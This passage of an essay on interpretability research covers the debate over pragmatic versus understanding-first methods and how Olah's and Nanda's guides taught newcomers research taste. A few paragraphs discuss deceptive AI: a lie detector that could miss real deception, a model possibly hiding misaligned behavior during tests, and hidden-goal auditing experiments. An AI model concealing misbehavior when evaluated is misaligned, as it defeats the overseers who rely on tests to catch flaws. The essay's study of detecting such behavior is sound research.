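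Olah's main safety reason for putting understanding first is the hope of catching dangerous flaws. This supports Gao's case, since nobody can write a proxy task for a flaw that nobody has thought of. Amodei adds a use in science. AI systems predict protein structures in ways that give biologists little insight, and interpretability might extract what the systems have learned, which a more accurate predictor would not do.

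A researcher named Richard made the broadest objection in the comments on DeepMind's post. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to explain beforehand how their theories would change the world, while considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Others in the thread replied that the vast majority of progress comes from smaller steps. The DeepMind team accepts that free exploration may produce the biggest discoveries and wants some of the field to pursue it. But it thinks researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it, though neither side has data on this.

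### When scores and explanations come apart

AxBench shows that a method can score well without explaining the model. Counting words, which doesn't use the model at all, detected concepts almost as well as the best methods. A linear probe, which uses the model's internal activations, was among the best at detection, but was nearly the worst method when Wu and colleagues steered the model with the directions it had found. The probe had found where information about a concept is available, which may not be what the model uses to write about that concept.

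Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, worries that such tests will decide which research survives. Interpretability researchers do the work of looking inside a model, then compete with methods that don't require it. On this view, the projects that last will be those that improved the test score, whether or not anyone learned how the model works. DeepMind's post gives a similar warning about its own approach. A lie detector that works only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss any serious deception.

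Research without an outside test has also gone wrong, and for longer. The Clarity team's reading of 4e:55 stood for six years before Cammarata changed his mind. Nobody published a check of whether later neurons use the car signal from the example that introduced superposition, although that circuit helped set the direction of the field. A practical task might not have caught either mistake, since a wrong label for one neuron rarely has practical consequences. Testing a prediction on new pictures could have caught the first, and examining the next layer's weights could have caught the second, neither of which requires a practical application.

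DeepMind's definition of a proxy task is broad enough to include tests of this kind. When the aim is understanding, any prediction that could turn out false counts, provided the subject matters for safety. Hidden-goal experiments satisfy both the side that values understanding and the side that values usefulness, because they measure whether people can find out something true about a model and they have a right answer. The Clarity team's auditing game was already a version of this in 2019.

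The Sonnet 4.5 score is useful, but it has two possible explanations. The model may have been hiding its misaligned behavior during tests, or the direction that researchers subtracted may also have carried something related to misbehavior, so that subtracting it caused the behavior. The DeepMind team thinks the second is unlikely but says researchers should check for it. The score would be the same in both cases, so researchers can distinguish them only if they know what the direction represents.

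In late 2026 the two camps still disagree, though more about where to put their effort than about what counts as evidence. DeepMind has probes working in Gemini, and it has not abandoned SAEs. It announced Gemma Scope 2, a new public collection of them, three weeks after publishing its pragmatic vision. On the ambitious side, Goodfire's November paper replaced neurons' strong activations with simulated ones, a test close to Gao's first measure. The result was well above zero, but Goodfire tested neurons individually, and Gao's goal is a model that still works when explanations replace all of its parts.

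## How newcomers were taught the stance

DeepMind's interpretability team doubts that a field can rely on research taste when so few people have it. Almost five years earlier, Olah had tried to work out how people could acquire it. He posted *Research Taste Exercises* in January 2021, just after leaving OpenAI. Wiblin says interpretability grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, so the original team can have trained only a few of them in person. The rest must have learned mostly from articles, courses, online guides and other mentors. Many of these materials are public, so it is fairly clear what people taught, but there is much less evidence about what newcomers learned.

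### Five exercises for a slow skill

Testing a research idea properly takes months, so Olah looked for cheaper feedback. He expected it to be less reliable but "orders of magnitude" more plentiful. He suggests five exercises:

1. Write a list of research ideas and have a respected mentor rate each from 1 to 10. Discuss the ones where the two of you still disagree after some reflection.
2. When someone else tries an idea you had, compare the result with what you expected. People who brainstorm a lot have tens or hundreds of ideas for each one they pursue, so others will test some of them for free.
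3. Interview nearby researchers about how they choose problems.
4. Read the history of science and ask why some researchers worked on important problems that their contemporaries ignored.
5. Examine your own taste and your community's. Ask where it has been wrong in the last few years, and state the strongest version of a rival school's view.

None of these exercises mentions neurons or microscopes. The first passes on whatever the mentor believes, and more ratings don't fix this. If a mentor's ratings are off by about 2 points at random, but are also 3 points too low for every project that involves a benchmark, then after 50 such ratings the random error in the average is only about 2/√50, or 0.3 points. The 3-point bias remains, so the student learns it almost exactly.

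The second exercise is a partial remedy, because the mentor doesn't decide how other people's experiments turn out. The fifth exercise addresses the prejudice directly. In January 2021, a student of circuits could have started with the critique Leavitt and Morcos had published three months earlier, and made the strongest case for measuring what a neuron contributes to the network before spending months studying it.

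Olah also describes three ways researchers go wrong. Some become attached to a direction they fell into by accident. He suggests spending a week or two every year or two listing the most promising alternatives and asking what they would choose if starting from scratch. Others wait for the perfect problem before doing any research, and he advises them to help with someone else's project first. Finally, some students whose interests differ from their advisor's bend their ideas into something the advisor will accept. He advises them to either move or temporarily adopt the group's interests. This is sensible career advice, but both options make the fifth exercise harder because they leave the group more uniform, with fewer people who disagree.

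Some of the researchers whose replies Olah added to the post rejected the first exercise altogether. Christian Szegedy, lead author of the paper that introduced InceptionV1, wrote that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his best work began with ideas everyone called useless. Olah saw a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people who ignored such criticism and failed are seldom asked for advice. He also suspected that many PhD students would struggle to set their own agenda from the start.

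Olah thanks Cammarata for discussing the exercises with him. Cammarata's 2026 essay is a good example of the fifth exercise, although nothing suggests that the exercise prompted it.

### What apprentices learn by working alongside someone

Later in 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*, Olah divided research skill into taste and technique. He compared technique to a chemist's skill with pipettes. In machine learning, it includes training models and even small habits in using a code editor. He thought the mentor's ratings were probably the most useful exercise for developing taste. He recommended pair programming, in which two people work on the same code, for learning technique because it passes on a lot that is hard to communicate otherwise.

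Olah also explained his own choice of problem as an attempt to beat the market. A researcher can work on what everyone agrees is important and make it happen slightly sooner, or look for something that others undervalue. He was betting that people can really understand neural networks with enough effort, a bet he said most other researchers were not making. Anyone who learned taste from his ratings would probably have adopted this bet too.

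Few documents record this kind of apprenticeship, so it is hard to know what people learned at OpenAI and Anthropic. Nanda is the best-documented case. In his AXRP interview, recorded after he had left Anthropic, he held himself to the "extremely high standard" of understanding the algorithms a network runs. He saw the core of the field as understanding a single trained network, even if that took a lot of time and effort. He also said it can be a mistake to be too goal-directed in basic science. These views are close to Olah's, but Nanda may have gone to Anthropic because he already agreed with Olah.

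Outsiders can see a little of how Anthropic's researchers work in their informal research notes. In the April 2024 installment, Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like those of a colleague who shares preliminary experiments for a few minutes at a lab meeting. This teaches readers to take unfinished observations seriously without treating them as established.

### Articles, a Slack channel and a course

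Olah thinks newcomers to many fields struggle because of "research debt", the build-up of poor explanations, half-digested ideas and bad notation. The journal *Distill* was partly an attempt to reduce it. It published the Clarity team's articles as a series of short pieces, with notebooks in which readers could rerun some of the analyses. The journal also had an open channel on the chat service Slack, #circuits, where newcomers could ask for small projects.

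In his 2020 conference talk, Olah reported that the channel had more than 300 members, about 20 of them active, and that about ten researchers from several institutions were working on circuits projects. That is a useful number of collaborators for such a young field, but these figures don't show what the inactive members learned from the channel.

In the same talk, Olah briefly teaches how to form and test a hypothesis, using a neuron called 4b:409 that fires for photographs of dogs' heads. He asks how anyone can know that it isn't a snout detector that responds to a large area, or a detector for a kind of fur found only on heads. He then shows a feature visualization with a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, which fits a dog-head detector better than either alternative. To study a neuron more carefully, he recommends borrowing methods from neuroscience, such as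 tuning curves. He also cites both skeptics, including Morcos and colleagues, and studies that report meaningful neurons, so his audience heard that researchers disagreed about whether neurons are meaningful.

*Zoom In* reached people well outside the Slack channel. AI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory program, included it as a reading in its alignment course, and TYPE III AUDIO published a narration for students. They heard the comparison with biology, through microscopes and cells, before anything about neurons. The most practical instruction comes later, where Olah and colleagues call their seven arguments for curve detectors a "useful, general toolkit" for testing other features.

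Students who read "Zoom In" also read the original verdict on 4e:55, the cat-and-car neuron. A careful student could have noticed that the paper did not apply most of its own toolkit to this neuron. A course reading list doesn't show whether anyone raised this in discussion, or whether the students also read the critics.

University groups also used the articles. *Meeting topic for April 23*, a notice on an Oregon State University mailing list, announces a discussion of the series focused on how different regions of a network specialize.

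*On Learning Mechanistic Interpretability* is a first-hand account by someone studying the subject as a side project. The learner started with Olah's appearance on the 80,000 Hours podcast and took from it the idea that interpretability is more like reading source code than testing behavior. They then worked through *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and exercises from ARENA, a set of coding tutorials by Callum McDougall. They pair each reading with an exercise on the same concepts to check that they understand the material well enough to use it.

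ARENA's exercises include building a small transformer, observing its activations directly, and patching (swapping in activations from another prompt), as Yavuz did. When Nanda recommended McDougall's earlier tutorials, he told readers to compare their work with the answers and check that they understood 80% of the solutions. Exercises like these give feedback within minutes, which Olah's cannot. The disadvantage is that someone already knows the answer, so a student can finish every exercise without having to decide whether a plausible label for an unfamiliar neuron is right.

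### Nanda's early guides

Nanda has probably written more for beginners than anyone else in the field, and at first he wanted above all to attract them. In an early guide to prerequisites, Nanda and Smith say people "wildly overestimate" the core skills they need. Nanda's *Mechanistic Interpretability Quickstart Guide*, written for a hackathon, is meant to help people do something useful in a weekend. In his talk *Concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability*, he said his main goal was to excite people.

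Nanda's main early guide, *Concrete Steps to Get Started in Transformer Mechanistic Interpretability* (2022), lists *Zoom In* among the introductions for people who don't yet know what the field is. He tells readers to spend at least a third of their time writing code and experimenting with models, to plot data often and in many ways, and to expect to spend time staring at the plots and being confused. He also tells them to replicate the main claims of any paper they study and to ask how its methods distinguish true beliefs about the model from false ones.

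Nanda also warns against inventing elaborate explanations for behavior that has a simple cause, which was the most common mistake he saw among junior researchers. If a model writes "York" after "New", for example, it may only be using a common pair of words. Nanda tells readers to rule out such pairs, and simple copying from earlier in the text, before they propose anything more complicated. He then tells them to look for evidence against their explanation, for instance by making many small edits to the prompt to see which ones break the behavior. He was happy for readers to use crude methods to find ideas, as long as they didn't rely on those methods.

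### What changed by 2025

Nanda taught skepticism from early on. By 2025 he had supervised more than 20 papers, and his advice on how researchers must treat their own results had become stricter.

| | Guide of 2022 | Posts and guide of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cherry-picking | Ask which parts of a paper look most cherry-picked | Include randomly selected examples in your own write-up |
| Other explanations | Rule out copying and common word pairs | Also spend five minutes listing ways the hypothesis could be false before testing it |
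| Simpler methods | No advice to compare against them | Show that a new method beats them, and tune both equally well |
| Timing of predictions | No advice | Record which results came before the claim and which came after |
| Choice of problem | Pick one that excites you | Pick almost anything at first, then avoid fads |

In *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), Nanda divides a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing specific hypotheses, and reducing the findings to a few well-supported claims. He thinks beginners often get stuck while exploring because they believe they should already have a hypothesis. He advises them to run many quick experiments at this stage and follow their curiosity. Later, they should expect some of their hypotheses to be wrong and some "beautiful methods" to lose to "dumb baselines".

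In *My Research Process* (2025), the second post in the series, Nanda says it is "totally fine" to study a single prompt in depth while exploring. Once researchers are testing a hypothesis, he wants more quantitative evidence, and he wants any case studies to use randomly chosen examples because it is easy to cherry-pick without noticing. He makes an exception for claims that something exists at least once, which would cover existence proofs such as the rabbit poem.

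Nanda also tells researchers to ask whether an observation is more likely under one hypothesis than another, and not only whether their favorite hypothesis predicts it. This is Bayesian reasoning, and the dispute over 4e:55 shows why it helps. Suppose a researcher starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the neuron detects a V shape rather than cats and cars. A response to a pointed cat face is about equally likely either way, so the odds stay the same however many such photographs the researcher collects. But suppose a strong response to the corner of a pool table has a probability of 0.8 if the neuron detects Vs and 0.1 if it detects cats and cars. Seeing that response multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.1 = 8, to 2 to 1 in favor of the V. Nanda adds that during exploration, most of the probability should usually go to "something I haven't thought of yet", so researchers should not become too confident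 in either hypothesis.

Nanda's guide *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (2025) gives the fullest instructions. One of its rules is that excitement is evidence against a result. Nanda reasons that most true results are dull, while a fair number of false ones are exciting. Suppose 50 of 100 results are true, and that 5 of the true ones and 20 of the false ones are exciting. Then only 20% of the exciting results are true (5 of 25), compared with 50% of all results. Olah and Jermyn's signal of structure could be an exception, but only where researchers have ruled out other sources of the pattern.

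The new emphasis on baselines probably owes something to his team's negative results on sparse autoencoders, which came out a month before the posts on research process. In the guide, he says researchers promoting a steering method should show that it works better than changing the model's instructions. Anyone with a complicated method should also remove each part in turn to see whether it matters. His example is a method for making models forget dangerous knowledge. Its inventors thought it depended on a meaningful direction in the model's activations, but later researchers found that a large enough vector in a random direction worked just as well.

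Nanda applies this skepticism to his own work. He is sure that at least one paper he co-authored in the previous year or two is "substantially false". He also warns newcomers about fads, including three he had worked on himself: toy models trained on small algorithmic tasks, circuits made of large model components, and incremental work on sparse autoencoders.

### What he kept from Olah and what he dropped

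Nanda still tells students to read their data, and his list of essential techniques includes looking at the examples that activate a feature most strongly. He considers openness to qualitative research one of the main reasons the field has made progress, because summary statistics lose so much information. But he thinks the best papers use close reading to discover something and measurements to confirm it, and that a paper with only one of these is probably missing something.

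He dropped the ambition he had described in 2023, calling it "basically doomed" in the 2025 guide. He suspects models have some high-level structure that people can understand, plus a long tail of obscure rules that matter less and less.

His advice on time differs just as much from the Clarity team's practice. He tells beginners to spend at most a month on the basics, do several projects of one to five days each, and then work in sprints of one or two weeks, switching to something else after each sprint unless the project looks truly promising. He also warns against the "common mistake" of finding one random anomaly and zooming in on it.

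The high-low frequency detectors began as an anomaly of this kind. Nanda's rules might still have allowed the work on them and the long study of curves, since he encourages people to continue when they are learning a lot. The rules are also meant for beginners, who can't yet tell a promising anomaly from a dead end. He says that exploration should eventually feel like play, but that this takes well-calibrated intuitions. But people who only do short projects may never develop the judgment they need for a long one.

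### Learning to predict a mentor

Nanda also supervises newcomers through MATS, a mentoring program in which participants work full time for several months, usually on a paper, and meet their mentor about once a week. He credits Olah with inspiring his exercises for taste, a term he defines more broadly to include noticing interesting anomalies and designing good experiments. Students rate their ideas privately before they see the mentor's ratings. Before each meeting they write down questions and predict the mentor's answers, then ask about any surprises. They also restate the mentor's reasoning in their own words and ask for corrections.

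Nanda describes a mentor's judgments as "supervised data", the machine learning term for examples with correct answers. This describes the exercise well, but it assumes the mentor is right. Olah's version had the same problem, but he paired it with the question about rival schools, and Nanda's list of exercises has no equivalent. Nanda does tell students to practice on published papers by reading the introduction and predicting the methods and results, which exposes them to other people's choices. He also warns that many mentors have poor taste and asks readers to ignore his views on fads if they believe in a direction he criticizes.

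Mentors in this field may be fairly new to it themselves. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda attributed much of his success to luck and timing, and said that in a small, fast-growing field a person can become one of the most experienced people "extremely fast". So many beginners read the same few guides that one person's change of mind can redirect much of their work. Nanda's view that sparse autoencoders were getting too much attention could therefore help or harm the field, depending on whether he is right.

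Nanda's public remarks continued in the same direction in 2026. Buteau's *Lessons from Neel Nanda* quotes a July podcast in which Nanda said that people may need to be "a bit more realistic" about understanding all the messy details. He also said it was increasingly important to understand the "psychology" of a language model. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's new approach, he argued that most possible research is not fruitful, so people need something that helps them fail fast. The 2025 guide is still dated September, though Nanda added links to his team's pragmatic program in December. Neither he nor Olah appears to have published new instructions for beginners since Cammarata's essay reopened the question of how to read a neuron.

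### Evidence of an effect on students

There seems to be no published survey or program evaluation of whether any of this teaching changed how newcomers do research. Olah wrote only that he thought his exercises had helped him and "the occasional person" he mentored, and that he was hardly an expert.

Nanda reports that people new to the field often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months of joining his MATS group. He selects the participants, though, and many applicants have already tried a small research project. Publication is also a poor measure of the skepticism he wants to teach. He estimates that at least half of papers are basically useless because their authors were not skeptical enough.

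He was also struck by how much his MATS participants had improved over six months. He attributes a good part of this to the better language models they used for coding, so the improvement is only weak evidence that his teaching worked.

Readers' comments on the 2025 guide show how a few people reacted soon after reading it, but not how they later worked. One recent graduate recognized their own habit of reading advice instead of starting work, and thanked Nanda for the push toward action. Another reader asked how a beginner can tell whether a question will lead to anything new. Nanda replied that this is a matter of taste and recommended "just not caring" at first. A third wondered why smart newcomers keep making the same mistakes, and suggested that people without the foundations may copy the surface features of work they admire.

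A better test would not be hard to run, because the papers are public. Someone could count how many papers by MATS participants include randomly selected examples and comparisons with simple methods, before and after Nanda's 2025 posts. The count would need a comparison group of papers by other newcomers from the same years, since standards may have risen everywhere. To test close reading itself, teachers could give students a network with hand-built neurons, as Cammarata and colleagues did for curves, and ask them to label the neurons and design experiments to check the labels. Because the teachers would know what each neuron does, they could count how many students labeled the neurons correctly, and how many of the others noticed that their first labels were wrong.
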